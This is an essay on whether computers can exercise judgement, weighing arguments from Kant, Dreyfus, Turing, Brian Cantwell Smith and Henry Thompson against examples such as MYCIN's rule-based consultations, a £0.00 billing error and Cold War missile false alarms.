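# Whether computers can have judgement: medical expert systems and Cold War false alarms

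## What does it mean to say that computers react but do not judge?

People who say that computers react but do not judge mean that a computer applies a fixed scheme to whatever data it receives, while a person can notice when the scheme does not suit the case. They conclude that people should keep the power to make grave decisions. The claim is part of an old debate about automation and took its familiar form in the 1970s and 1980s, when computer scientists were writing programs to advise doctors and the nuclear powers relied on computers to watch for attack. People still make the claim today, often with examples from that period. *AI and the human factor* (2024), a piece in the Vatican's newspaper, L'Osservatore Romano, discusses Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to believe a computer's report of American missiles, and offers his decision as a model for any discussion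 of AI in war.

The programs that advised doctors were expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules and apply them to a case. The best-known example, MYCIN, advised physicians on blood infections and meningitis. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI research, describes how expert systems are usually built. Each rule has a pattern and an action. The program compares the pattern with the facts about the case. If they match, it carries out the action; if they don't, it tries another rule. All its questions and recommendations result from repeating these steps. McCarthy thought such programs impressive within their specialism but "brittle", meaning that they perform well on the range of cases their designers had in mind and fail suddenly outside it. He adds that brittle programs usually do not recognise their own limitations.

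An early-warning system is the chain of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and reports them. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none. False alarms are most dangerous under launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles on the report of an attack alone, before any enemy warhead has landed. Alan Borning points out in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the warning time is minutes at best, and that nuclear forces could not function in that time without fast computers to process the warning.

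### The argument in four steps

Different writers put the argument differently, but most versions come down to this:

1. A computer applies a fixed scheme. It produces the output that its procedure assigns to an input, without asking whether the procedure fits the case.
2. Judgement means deciding what a particular situation is and what it calls for, and this includes seeing when the available scheme does not fit.
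3. Grave decisions need judgement.
4. So people must keep the authority to make grave decisions, including the power to reject what a machine reports or advises.

The behaviour in step 1 can be called schematic reaction. The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture at St George's House gives a recent version of that step, describing algorithms as "wholly determinate procedures" for solving a given problem. The philosopher L. Nagl goes further and calls the so-called autonomy of AI a "sensor-directed performance automatism", while granting that machine learning lets a program adapt to new data. Jacob Palme's *Can Computers Decide what is Legal and Illegal?* condenses steps 1 and 2 into the argument that computers should not be judges because, unlike people, they cannot understand that rules have exceptions.

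The conclusion follows from steps 1 to 3 only if people also exercise judgement when the moment comes, which those steps do not guarantee. The Stanley Center draws a lesson from Petrov about the importance of human decisions, but concedes in the same passage that another officer might well have trusted the warning system and reported an attack. The usual remedy is a human in the loop, meaning that the machine's output has no effect until a person approves it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) accepts the worry about letting AI decide on nuclear use but still finds the matter more complex than keeping a human in the loop. If the person approves whatever appears on the screen, the arrangement formally satisfies step 4 but provides none of the judgement that step 3 requires.

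Step 3 is also less obvious than it sounds. An airbag controller determines within milliseconds whether to inflate the airbag. A life may depend on the result, yet nobody proposes waiting for the driver's consent. A defender of the argument can reply that the engineers did the judging in advance, when they decided what counts as a crash. That seems right to me as a description, but it creates a problem for the argument. If some grave decisions need no judgement at the moment of action, the defender has to explain which ones do.

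### A correct program and a bill for £0.00

A computer can do exactly what its designers asked and still do the wrong thing. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, Henry Thompson's 1980s article on computers and nuclear weapons, gives the example of a billing program whose one rule is to subtract the units a customer has already paid for from the total units used and send a bill for the difference. A customer who has used 1,200 units and paid for 900 gets a bill for 300. If the customer has paid for all 1,200, the difference is zero, and the program still sends a bill, for £0.00.

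The subtraction is correct, the hardware works, and the program conforms to its specification, which states what situations the system should recognise and what it should do in each. The fault is in the specification, because its designers never considered a customer who owes nothing. A clerk given the same written rule would probably have understood the purpose of bills and thrown this one away.

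The £0.00 bill shows that *this* program failed in a situation nobody had foreseen, but it leaves open whether computers in general can judge. One more line in the program, telling it to send nothing when the difference is zero, removes the failure. Someone may then overpay and receive a bill for a negative sum, and the programmer will have to add another line. The list of exceptions for household billing may be short enough to finish, or a differently built program might work out what bills are for and need no list. It is also possible that no program could ever do that. The £0.00 bill is compatible with all three possibilities.

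Companies do send bills like this. In May 2023 a customer of the British energy supplier OVO, posting as MCH59, reported in *Letter for £0.00 outstanding debit balance* a threatening letter about a debt of £0.00 on an account in credit. By the customer's account, OVO's staff said that they knew of a fault, that many tens of thousands of collection letters had gone out in error, and that more would follow until the company found the cause. Other customers described threats to refer the non-existent debt to credit agencies. A member of OVO's staff later wrote that the company had fixed the problem. The evidence is customers' testimony and a few staff replies, and nobody in the discussion explained the cause, so the letters may have come from a sound program with a gap in its specification or from a broken one. People can also react schematically, which complicates the contrast with the sensible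 clerk. Another customer who rang about the letter found the call-centre staff adamant that it was no mistake.

### The claims inside the slogan

The statement "computers react but do not judge" usually combines three claims, and different evidence bears on each. The claims are that machines lack the capacity to judge (the capacity claim), that they fail in situations nobody foresaw (the unforeseen-case claim), and that people should decide regardless of what machines can do (the authority claim).

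Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing at the University of Toronto, defended the capacity claim in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He applied it both to programs with hand-written rules and to systems trained on examples. In his terms, both kinds only "reckon", meaning that they manipulate representations without any commitment to the world those representations stand for. Counting a machine's failures could not settle this claim, since the machine might fail for other reasons, and counting its successes might not settle it either.

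Borning argues for the unforeseen-case claim on engineering grounds. To specify a system, its designers must anticipate every circumstance in which someone might use it and describe the right action in each, which nobody can do for a complex system. Records of actual failures are good evidence for this claim. A machine without judgement can still avoid such failures if its designers have foreseen everything. For example, a program that plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions never encounters a new one. So the capacity claim can be true of a machine that never fails, and the unforeseen-case claim can be true while the capacity claim remains unsettled.

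The authority claim does not depend on what machines can do. *Judging Computation* (David M. Berry, 2024) quotes Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who granted in 1976 that computers can make judicial decisions but insisted that they "ought not be given such tasks". In The Kurzweil Library's *Can Computers Decide?*, a former AI researcher expects machines to decide better than people in many matters, but reaches much the same conclusion, that the real question is whether we want them to decide. In contrast to both, James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argues that a significant part of the assessment should be empirical, so that what computers prove to do well would affect which decisions people give them.

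Writers in this debate often move from one claim to another without saying so. Zeynep Pamuk (2023) identifies one such move in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*. She finds Smith's conception of judgement highly idealised. She argues that it may work as a standard for genuine intelligence, but that its implications for when and how to deploy AI are less clear than he suggests. A hospital deciding whether to use a program wants to know how often the program errs, on which patients, and who would notice. The program's lack of an existential commitment to the world is, at most, a reason to expect certain errors.

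The claim that computers fail in unforeseen situations also does not show on its own that people should have authority over decisions, since people fail in such situations too. One would have to show that people do better in the same situations, with the same time and information.

### What "judgement" can mean

The claim is hard to assess partly because "judgement" has more than one meaning. In one common use, a judgement is a verdict, and good judgement means getting verdicts right, as when a physician judges that an infection is bacterial and the laboratory later confirms it. In this sense a machine judges well whenever its answers are good, and McCarthy reports that MYCIN, used as intended, scored on a par with experts in bacterial disease.

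Step 2 of the argument depends on a different ability, that of handling a new case. Smith says that if he seemed to see the coffee cup in front of him leap two inches into the air, he would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, or that someone had jostled the desk, and would look for the mistake. A system with this ability treats an absurd result as evidence that something is wrong with the scheme that produced it. Giving a system cases that its designers did not plan for is a rough test of this ability. The billing program fails the test, although nearly all its bills are correct verdicts.

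People also use "judgement" to mean making a decision one's own and answering for it afterwards. The University of Toronto, announcing Smith's book on the subject, gives his definition as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". In his own essay, Smith adds that whoever judges must have something at stake. Accuracy on strange cases, however great, would not alone meet this condition.

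An English court case shows how commitment works when no person has looked at the decision. Lisa Ferguson had left British Gas for another supplier, but the company kept sending her demands and threats for eight months. She sued for harassment. British Gas argued, among other things, that a computer had generated the letters, so she need not have taken them as seriously as letters from an individual. Pinsent Masons report in *Debt collection can be harassment* that Lord Justice Jacob rejected this argument, saying that "real people are responsible for programming and entering material into the computer". The Court of Appeal decided only that there was a case to answer, and the company then settled. Still, by the court's reasoning, the company remained responsible for the letters because the machine could not answer for them.

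Some disagreements are smaller than they look, because the two sides use "judgement" in different senses. Someone who cites a program's high score is talking about verdicts, while an opponent who says that no program can answer to a patient's family is talking about commitment, and both may be right. The L'Osservatore Romano piece switches between senses within a page. It quotes Pope Francis as saying that autonomous weapons can never be "morally responsible subjects", which concerns commitment. Then it credits Petrov with the same moral judgement for working out that a real attack would probably involve more than a single missile. That inference took nerve, and perhaps moral seriousness made him careful, but it was an inference about what had happened. Whether a machine could draw it is a separate question from whether a machine can be a moral subject.

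### Why medicine and missile warning

*Artificial intelligence and expert systems*, an article on military medicine, notes that many early expert systems, including MYCIN and CADUCEUS, were designed for diagnosis or treatment. In medicine, the program could be compared with a human specialist doing the same task, which is rarely possible in the debate over computer judgement. There was also a doctor between the program's advice and the patient. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limitations. An observer can therefore ask concretely what the doctor contributes that the rules do not.

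Missile warning is the harder case because it lacks much of what makes a computer's medical advice tolerable. A physician can usually order another test, but the officer at a warning console has only minutes. The German computing association FIfF described the data in 2021 as vague, uncertain and incomplete, so assessing an alarm also requires a view of the political situation and of the opponent. A country that launches on a false warning gets no chance to correct the program afterwards, as a billing department can after sending out bills for £0.00. Borning adds that engineers come to trust a complex system after long use under real conditions, which for nuclear command would mean repeated grave crises or war itself.

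Supporters of the argument could also cite a public record of false alarms from 1960 onwards. These incidents cannot show how reliably people catch false alarms, because one that people failed to catch might have started a nuclear war that left nobody to write about it.

Many accounts also assume that the false warnings came from errors of calculation. L'Osservatore Romano describes a war that "machine error" would have triggered and an electronic brain that was wrong, and the Stanley Center warns of "miscalculation caused by technical error". Thompson, who argues against automatic launch as strongly as anyone, disagrees. He writes that when a company apologises for a computer's mistake, it means that the machine applied a rule in a context where the rule did not belong, not that it added 2 and 2 and got 5.

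The cause of a false alarm matters a great deal to the argument. If a component breaks and random numbers reach the screen, the system has not applied its scheme to the world, and the incident is evidence about hardware. If an operator feeds test data into a live system, the system accurately reports an attack invented for an exercise. A false alarm resembles the £0.00 bill, and so supports the unforeseen-case claim, only when working equipment applies its specification to real signals that the designers never considered. Borning's examples include a failed chip, a test tape and a rising moon. "Calculation error" fits none of them well, and deciding which of them bear on judgement requires checking the records of the individual incidents.

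## Why might following rules never amount to judgement?

One more line of code would have stopped the bill for £0.00, and a cleverer program might not have needed the extra line. Some philosophers and computer scientists think no such improvement could ever amount to judgement. They make three main arguments. The first is that applying a rule already takes judgement, so rules cannot supply it. The second is that judging means caring whether one is right, and computers do not care. The third, which comes from engineering, is that designers cannot list in advance every situation a system will meet.

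### The regress of rules

The oldest argument comes from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, A132–134/B171–174). Kant calls the understanding the faculty of rules, and judgement the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a given rule. He denies that further rules could teach anyone to do this, because the learner would again have to tell whether the case fell under each further rule. He concludes that a teacher can supply rules but that judgement comes only with practice. One of his examples is a physician who knows many fine rules of pathology, and could teach them well, yet goes wrong with an actual patient because he cannot tell whether the case falls under them.

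Suppose the night staff on a hospital ward must call the consultant if a patient gets worse. A nurse finds that a patient's blood pressure has dropped slightly and has to decide whether that counts as worse. The hospital can add a rule that "worse" means a systolic pressure below 90. But a reading of 85 might come from a patient whose pressure is always about 88, or from a cuff that has slipped down the arm. A rule about slipped cuffs would help, but the nurse would still have to decide whether a cuff had slipped too far for the reading to be reliable.

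Applied to computers, the argument runs like this:

1. Applying a rule to a case requires a decision that the case falls under the rule.
2. If a further rule settles that decision, then applying the further rule requires another decision, and so on without end.
3. People do apply rules, so at some point they must decide without a rule to tell them how. That ability is judgement.
4. A computer has nothing to go on but rules.
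5. So a computer cannot judge.

Kant's text supports the first three steps. The last two are modern, and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defended a version of them in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), a critique of the AI research of his day. He thought the hard part was relevance. Someone who bets on horses usually looks at the horse's age, its past races and the jockey's record. But on a particular day, the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner may be what matters. A programmer can add allergies and quarrels to the list, but the list of facts that might matter is endless, and in most races nearly all of them are irrelevant. So the program also needs a way to tell which facts to consider.

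Dreyfus found a regress like Kant's in how a program decides which facts are relevant. Relevance depends on the context, but to recognise the context, the program must pick out its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on some wider context. Either the series of wider contexts never ends, or the program recognises the last one without interpreting anything. Dreyfus thought that neither could work for a program that starts from a stock of separate facts. He thought people avoid the problem because they are always in some situation already and experience the next one as a change in it.

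In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing had already answered a similar argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. He imagined a driver whose rule is to stop at red and go at green, and who meets a faulty light that shows both. Stopping may be safest, but it can cause some new difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he disagreed that this shows people are not machines. As he reconstructed the argument, anyone who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, people have no such set, and so people are not machines. This is a fallacy. Anyone who has swum the Channel can swim, but it doesn't follow that someone who hasn't swum it can't swim.

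Turing thought that people miss the fallacy because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that someone can have in mind and act on, such as "stop at red". A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a body, and his example was that if you pinch a man he will squeak. It is fairly obvious that people have no complete set of rules of conduct, but much less obvious that no complete laws of behaviour exist, since only scientific observation could find them and nobody can ever say that we have searched enough. Something can also obey exact laws that an observer cannot work out. Turing's example was a small program of his on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried.

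This distinction is a problem for step 4. Steps 1 to 3 are about rules of conduct, which someone has to understand and apply. In a computer's circuits, a voltage arrives and a switch changes state, without anything having to read an instruction and decide that it fits. The regress ends there in a machine, much as it presumably ends somewhere in a person's nervous system. If the regress prevented computers from applying rules, no payroll program could work, because applying even the simplest rule would require judgement first.

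Dreyfus had an answer to Turing's reply. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argued that AI researchers were programming statements about the world and rules for using them, which are much closer to rules of conduct than to the physics of the brain. That seems a fair answer, though it narrows his conclusion. The regress now counts against programs that work from explicit statements, as the medical programs of the 1970s did, and leaves open what other machines could do. Kant thought that examples sharpen a person's judgement, so his argument does not settle whether a program could acquire judgement from examples.

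### Commitment to the world

Brian Cantwell Smith's argument applies more widely, because it covers computer systems whether or not anyone wrote their rules by hand. He set it out at length in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Smith had built computer systems himself. According to the notice of his talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, he designed a programming language in the 1980s and spent fifteen years as a scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In the talk he expects reckoning, his name for what computers do, to produce systems that change the world, but he denies that it amounts to judgement.

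Smith's argument has three premises. First, a representation can be wrong, and whoever judges has to go by the world rather than the representation when the two disagree. He calls this deferring. Second, a system can defer only if the difference between right and wrong matters to it. Third, nothing matters to the computers built so far, although they represent the world in ways that matter to their users. He writes that "they don't give a damn," in a passage from the book that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell quotes in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026).

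Lucy Keer's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) discusses an example from the book that illustrates the first premise. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer does this, a trickster swaps your stick for another, and your file ends up on the trickster's stick. Smith's complaint is that the computer has no way to distinguish the particular stick you meant from whatever fits the description "the stick in slot A". Your own stick is now in the trickster's pocket, where it has no effect on the computer. Smith thinks the purpose of representation is to let a system behave properly towards things, like your stick, that are not acting on it at the moment.

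Smith's USB example mostly describes judgement as an ability that one can test, rather than a condition that no performance could meet. A programmer could make the computer record the serial number of your stick and refuse to write to any other. The trickster could then forge the number. No set of checks will defeat every trickster, but you would also be fooled if someone handed you a perfect duplicate of your own stick. A more telling difference between you and the computer is that when you find the file missing that evening, you remember the visitor who was standing by the desk. An experimenter could arrange trials like this for a machine, spread over hours or days, and count how often it discovers that its picture of the situation was wrong and revises it. A machine that did well would have shown a good part of what Smith means by deferring.

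Caring is harder to test. Imagine two systems that do equally well in every trial anyone can devise, but only one cares about being right. If Smith accepts that such a pair is possible, then no performance could show that a system cares, and knowing that a program doesn't care wouldn't help us predict what it will do. If he says the pair is impossible, because a system that cares about nothing will sooner or later stop checking, he is making a prediction about performance that a machine could prove wrong.

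Smith's words support both readings. When he says that reckoning systems "fall so spectacularly short" in some respects, he seems to be talking about what they do. But he also defines judgement by a system's existential commitment to its own existence, and it is unclear what test could reveal such a commitment. Keer similarly reports that she often cannot tell whether Smith is sketching a particular mechanism or leaving a placeholder for a future theory. In a comment on her post, David Chapman, who had not read the book, guessed that its main observation was that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" could mean, and that AI systems entirely lack it. He thought this right and important. But if nobody clearly understands what caring about the world means, it is hard to be sure that a given machine lacks it.

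A defender of Smith might answer that some cases are clear even without a definition. Nobody needs a theory of caring to see that a pocket calculator doesn't care about sums. This answer works for calculators, and probably for the billing program. It gets weaker as a machine's behaviour gets closer to that of something that does care, and those are the machines people disagree about.

Smith's distinction also does not separate all people from all machines. He calls judgement the standard to which human thinking "should aspire", which implies that people often fall short of it. One of his two fears about AI, as Mitchell quotes him, was that people too impressed by reckoning would come to expect only reckoning of each other. An official who stamps forms without thinking about the applicants fails his standard, as the computer does. He did not rule out that a machine could ever meet it, but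 he claimed that no past or present approach to AI, and none he could foresee, had begun to deal with the question. Schrier's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* summarises his view that more computing power would not help, because the barrier lies in how algorithms engage with the world.

Smith died in 2025, and some of those who have since spoken in his honour think that his case still holds against language models, the learned systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) quotes the AI and consciousness researcher Güven Güzeldere, who thinks these models confirm Smith's critique rather than escaping it. Mitchell agrees. Smith considered dividing the world into objects and properties to be the main achievement of intelligence, and she says language models get that division ready-made from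 text that people have written. Her argument is about where a model's concepts come from, and it does not show that someone who learns concepts from others must use them badly. Human children also get most of their concepts from other people.

Henry Thompson, a friend of Smith's, suggested how commitment might affect the quality of a decision. In *Computational Systems, Responsibility and Moral Sensibility* (2000), he imagines a mechanical magistrate and considers why people accept judgement from a human one. A human judge is responsible for the sentence and also takes responsibility for it, and Thompson thinks the implications of this for the judge are a factor in the decision. He adds that people depend on a judge's compassion, which comes from recognising the humanity that judge and accused share.

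Thompson noticed that this creates a circle. Children acquire a moral sense by taking part in a community before they have shown that they have one. Adults let them take part because they remember acquiring a moral sense that way themselves. A machine might need the same chance to learn, but nobody has the same grounds for giving it one. If Thompson is right, people could refuse a machine the standing of a judge for reasons that have little to do with how well it would decide.

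### Gaps in the specification

Thompson had earlier made a case against automatic launch on warning that doesn't depend on a theory of caring, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, which he wrote with an Edinburgh group called Computing and Social Responsibility. The surviving web copy of the article is undated, but it mentions that NATO and the Warsaw Pact have both recently installed medium-range missiles, and NATO's first ones arrived in late 1983. In August 1985 Thompson presented a version of the argument at an AI conference, under the title *Empowering Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, and thanked both the Edinburgh group and Smith. Smith had ended a paper that summer with almost the same words as the title of Thompson's article. The article therefore probably dates from 1984 or 1985, though it could be slightly later.

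Thompson distinguishes hardware, software and system. The hardware is the physical machine, the software is the instructions it obeys, and the system is the whole arrangement, including the connections to the outside world, the setting in which it operates and the part people play. He grants that engineers may be able to build reliable hardware, and that programmers may be able to write software that meets its specification. The system as a whole can still do the wrong thing, as with the bill for £0.00.

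He objects to automation only when two conditions hold together: the task is so complex and sensitive to context that describing every possible situation is extremely difficult, and nobody can correct the resulting mistakes through the ordinary cycle of use, failure and modification. Household billing, which deals in simple, separate things like account balances, meets neither condition. An automatic launch system meets both, because it allows no second chance and has to interpret infrared readings and radar echoes, which may come from missiles or, as in the alarm of 1960, from the rising moon.

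The conference paper explains "sensitive to context" more precisely. People happily leave a furnace to a thermostat because temperature is almost always the only thing that matters in deciding whether the furnace should be on. With a more complicated task, someone can always object "But what if...", and each such objection points to a dimension that the specification has left out. According to Thompson, people differ from special-purpose systems because they can bring a normally irrelevant dimension into a decision, as Dreyfus's gambler does on hearing about the goldenrod.

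Thompson's real-life example is the blackout of November 1965, which cut off power to New York and much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. By his account, all the computer systems that controlled the grid worked exactly as specified. But the specification had not anticipated a particular combination of generator problems, so the systems applied the wrong rules, which led to further unforeseen problems. The official inquiry by the US Federal Power Commission explained the blackout somewhat differently, tracing its start to a protective relay on a transmission line from a hydroelectric station in Ontario. Engineers had set the relay to disconnect the line above a certain load, and by 1965 the line's ordinary load had risen close to that level. When the relay tripped, the power shifted to the neighbouring lines, which then tripped too.

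This version supports Thompson's main point, since the relay did just what its setting required and the result was a disaster. It fits less well with his claim that such gaps are unavoidable. A relay is much simpler than a computer, and the missing circumstance was not unusual. Somebody who compared the setting with the load at the time could have found the problem in an afternoon. Some gaps in a specification may be impossible to foresee, but others appear because conditions change and nobody rechecks the specification.

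Smith gave the more thorough explanation of why such gaps arise. His paper *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, criticised program verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program is "correct". He pointed out that designers always start by forming a model of the world, a simplified picture that keeps some details and ignores the rest, and then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. Designers of traffic lights, for example, may use a model in which vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road. Bicycles do not fit this model, so cyclists sometimes wait a long time.

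A proof of correctness shows that a program satisfies its specification. Smith gives an example in which a program proved correct still doesn't do what you want. Suppose you want a program to factor numbers, and you specify that for a given number *C* it should produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. You prove the program correct and try it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 is 14, but you forgot to exclude 1. You add that neither number may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call such proofs proofs of correctness, and proposed the name "relative consistency". They establish that two formal descriptions agree with each other. Whether either description agrees with the world, or with what anyone wanted, is a separate question, and he said there was no theory for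 it.

Specifications for physical things leave out even more. Smith imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A cool plastic bag might satisfy it, and so might a refrigerator that fires projectiles when the door opens. A customer who switches on a toaster inside a working refrigerator could complain that the refrigerator breaks the temperature clause. Among people these gaps hardly matter, because both sides read the contract against a background of common sense, but a program works only from what is in the specification.

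Thompson and Smith both argue that automatic launch can be tested only by simulation, and that a simulation repeats the specification's gaps. Whoever builds the simulator decides which situations it will contain, and works from the same picture of the world as the designers did. If nobody thought of the moon when writing the specification, nobody will put a moon in the simulator. This is a strong point, but Thompson goes too far when he says that the system cannot be tested live in its actual setting. The part of an early-warning system that detects attacks can run for years, connected to real radars but with no power to launch anything, and each false alarm in that time reveals a gap. Such a trial would still miss some of the circumstances in which the system would matter most. It cannot include a real attack, and it may not include a grave crisis, when the signals and the behaviour of everyone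 involved would be different.

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objected that Smith had made the gap between model and world look more general than it is. A count of five oranges in a bowl ignores their colour, weight and taste, yet it is exactly right. Ladkin argued that when a system's task concerns only such mathematical features, a proof can tell us something about the world itself. He therefore thought it more useful to ask which kinds of system can be proved to meet their requirements. But he agreed with Smith that the requirements, which state what the users want, are the weak point, and that nobody can verify them the way one verifies a program. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, holds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". Ladkin's objection therefore helps little with missile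 warning, where identifying the object behind a radar echo is not a matter of counting.

The more serious objection is that human training is incomplete too. No medical school describes every patient its students will meet, and no air force describes every signal that might appear on a screen. Smith agrees that if the world is infinitely rich, no prior picture captures it fully, whether the picture is in a program or in someone's head. He observes that nobody expects people to be "correct" in the way computer scientists expect programs to be. An army tells soldiers to obey orders but can still court-martial one who obeys an order to murder civilians. It relies on soldiers' judgement when their instructions don't fit the situation.

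When computers are compared with people, the argument from incomplete specifications shows less than Thompson claims. Thompson writes at one point that *infallible* automated decision-making is impossible, and later that a *reliable* automatic launch system is impossible, "not ever". The argument supports only the first claim. The second depends on how often the system fails, and a gap in a specification shows only that it can fail. A program with many gaps may still make fewer mistakes than a tired person. To show that people do better, Thompson has to appeal to their ability to bring in an unexpected dimension, and that claim needs its own evidence. Some evidence counts against it. Smith notes that the designers of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station allowed for considerable human intervention, but that the operators failed to act appropriately in the 1979 accident.

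Thompson is more careful in the conference paper, where he assumes that no aspect of human intelligence is in principle beyond an artefact. He concludes that machines would need something like human general intelligence to safely perform complex tasks with serious consequences. It would be difficult to tell whether a machine had it, because the ability to cope with the unexpected is "almost by definition" hard to test, since a test consists of things the examiner expected. Thompson admits that society does not test people for this ability either, but trains doctors, judges and pilots on the assumption that they have it. He suggests that the only trustworthy test is whether a machine can pass as human in ordinary life. But that would test resemblance to people, and a machine might handle strange cases well without resembling a person.

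Doing better than a person is also not always good enough. Thompson weighs a risk by multiplying the probability of failure by the harm it would do, and on that basis he thought automatic control of the power grid was probably worth having, despite the 1965 blackout. The same calculation gives a different answer for nuclear weapons. Suppose an automatic launch system had one chance in a thousand each year of starting a war by mistake, and human officers in its place had two in a thousand. Over forty years, the chance of at least one mistaken war would be about 4 per cent with the machine and about 8 per cent with the officers. Hardly anyone would accept either risk, even though the machine's is lower.

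Thompson and Smith both saw that this takes the argument away from the contrast between people and computers. Thompson doubted that any system, "human, artifact or hybrid", could rationally be expected to decide within eight minutes whether an attack was under way and whether to respond. Smith wrote that people should be uneasy about a plan to let a machine decide in seconds to annihilate Europe, and for very similar reasons about a plan to let a person decide that quickly. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

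## How did a medical expert system reach its advice?

A team at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. The team wrote nearly all of the program's medical knowledge as explicit if-then rules, so it is the kind of program that Dreyfus's regress argument counts against. It started with about 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), edited by two of its members, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, describes the project in enough detail for a reader to follow a consultation from the first question to the prescription.

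### A consultation

William van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes excerpts from a consultation about a 55-year-old man called Fred Braun. MYCIN asks for the patient's name, sex and age, and then whether the laboratory has grown any organisms from his samples. The doctor answers yes. When the program asks where the sample came from, the doctor types "BLOD", and the program corrects the spelling.

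Nobody has identified the organism yet, but the laboratory has found that it is gram-negative, which means that it does not keep the violet dye of a standard staining test. Under the microscope it looks like a rod with tapering ends. MYCIN later asks where the organism probably entered the body. The doctor answers "GI", for the gastrointestinal tract, and types a 6 in brackets to show some doubt. The program also asks whether Braun has burns (no), weakened defences against infection (no) or a fever (yes).

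MYCIN then prints its diagnosis that Braun has bacteria in his blood and that the organism may be *E. coli*, *Klebsiella*, *Enterobacter* or *Klebsiella pneumoniae*. After some more questions, it recommends giving 119 milligrams of the antibiotic gentamicin into a vein every eight hours for ten days, and advises the doctor to change the dose if the kidneys fail. It calculates the dose at 1.7 milligrams per kilogram, which fits a patient of 70 kilograms. It recommends only gentamicin because that drug covers all four possible organisms.

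### Working backwards from a goal

The questions come from backward chaining, a procedure in which the program starts with what it has to establish and looks for rules that would establish it. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, explains that a whole consultation is an attempt to apply one rule, the goal rule, to the patient. Under this rule, if some organism needs treatment and the program has also considered organisms that the laboratory may have missed, the program lists the drugs that might work and chooses the best.

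To apply the goal rule, MYCIN has to establish whether any organism needs treatment, so it retrieves the rules that have this as their conclusion. One is that an organism needs treatment if it is associated with significant disease. MYCIN then has to establish whether the disease is significant. Another rule is that it probably is if the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body, such as the blood. No rule can establish where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

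MYCIN prompts the doctor for laboratory results directly, because the doctor may already have them. Even a doctor has to infer some other facts, such as whether an organism is a contaminant that got into the sample by accident. The program first tries to infer these from its rules, and prompts the doctor only if the rules fail. When the doctor doesn't know an answer, MYCIN ignores any rule that depends on it.

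The rules that identify organisms are short. One of them, RULE036, amounts to this:

*If the organism is gram-negative, has the shape of a rod and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is Bacteroides.*

Some of what looks like common sense in a consultation comes from the order of a rule's conditions. *NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) discusses a rule that links alcoholism with one cause of bacterial meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The rule requires the patient to be at least 17 before it considers alcoholism. MYCIN tests the conditions in order and stops at the first false one, so it never reaches the question of whether a four-year-old is an alcoholic. MYCIN contains no information about children and alcohol. The person who wrote the rule had thought about that in advance and put the age condition first.

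The doctor at the keyboard supplies judgement too. One of MYCIN's questions is whether the dose of a drug given earlier was "adequate". The book's chapter *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that the rules work only if the doctor and the rule's author mean the same thing by the word. So the doctor, like Kant's physician, still has to judge whether the case fits the rule, and the program accepts the answer as given.

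### The arithmetic of certainty

Few signs of infection are conclusive on their own, so MYCIN attaches a certainty factor to each fact and to most of its rules. A factor of 1 means a statement is certainly true, −1 that it is certainly false, and 0 that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against it balances. Doctors enter how certain they are as a whole number between −10 and 10, which the program divides by ten. Shortliffe chose whole numbers partly to discourage doctors from reading them as probabilities.

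Another of the rules gives evidence of 0.7 for *Streptococcus* if an organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains. Suppose the doctor is sure of the first two conditions but enters 8 for the third. MYCIN calculates as follows:

1. The evidence as a whole gets the certainty of its weakest condition, which is 0.8. If any condition had a certainty of 0.2 or less, MYCIN would drop the rule.
2. The program multiplies the strength of the rule by the certainty of the evidence: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
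3. Suppose a second rule also supports *Streptococcus*, with a result of 0.4. Two supporting results *a* and *b* combine as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so the new factor is 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44 = 0.736.

After the first result, 0.44 of the distance to certainty remains, and the second result covers four tenths of that. The order of the results does not matter. If both results count against a conclusion, the program combines their sizes in the same way and makes the total negative.

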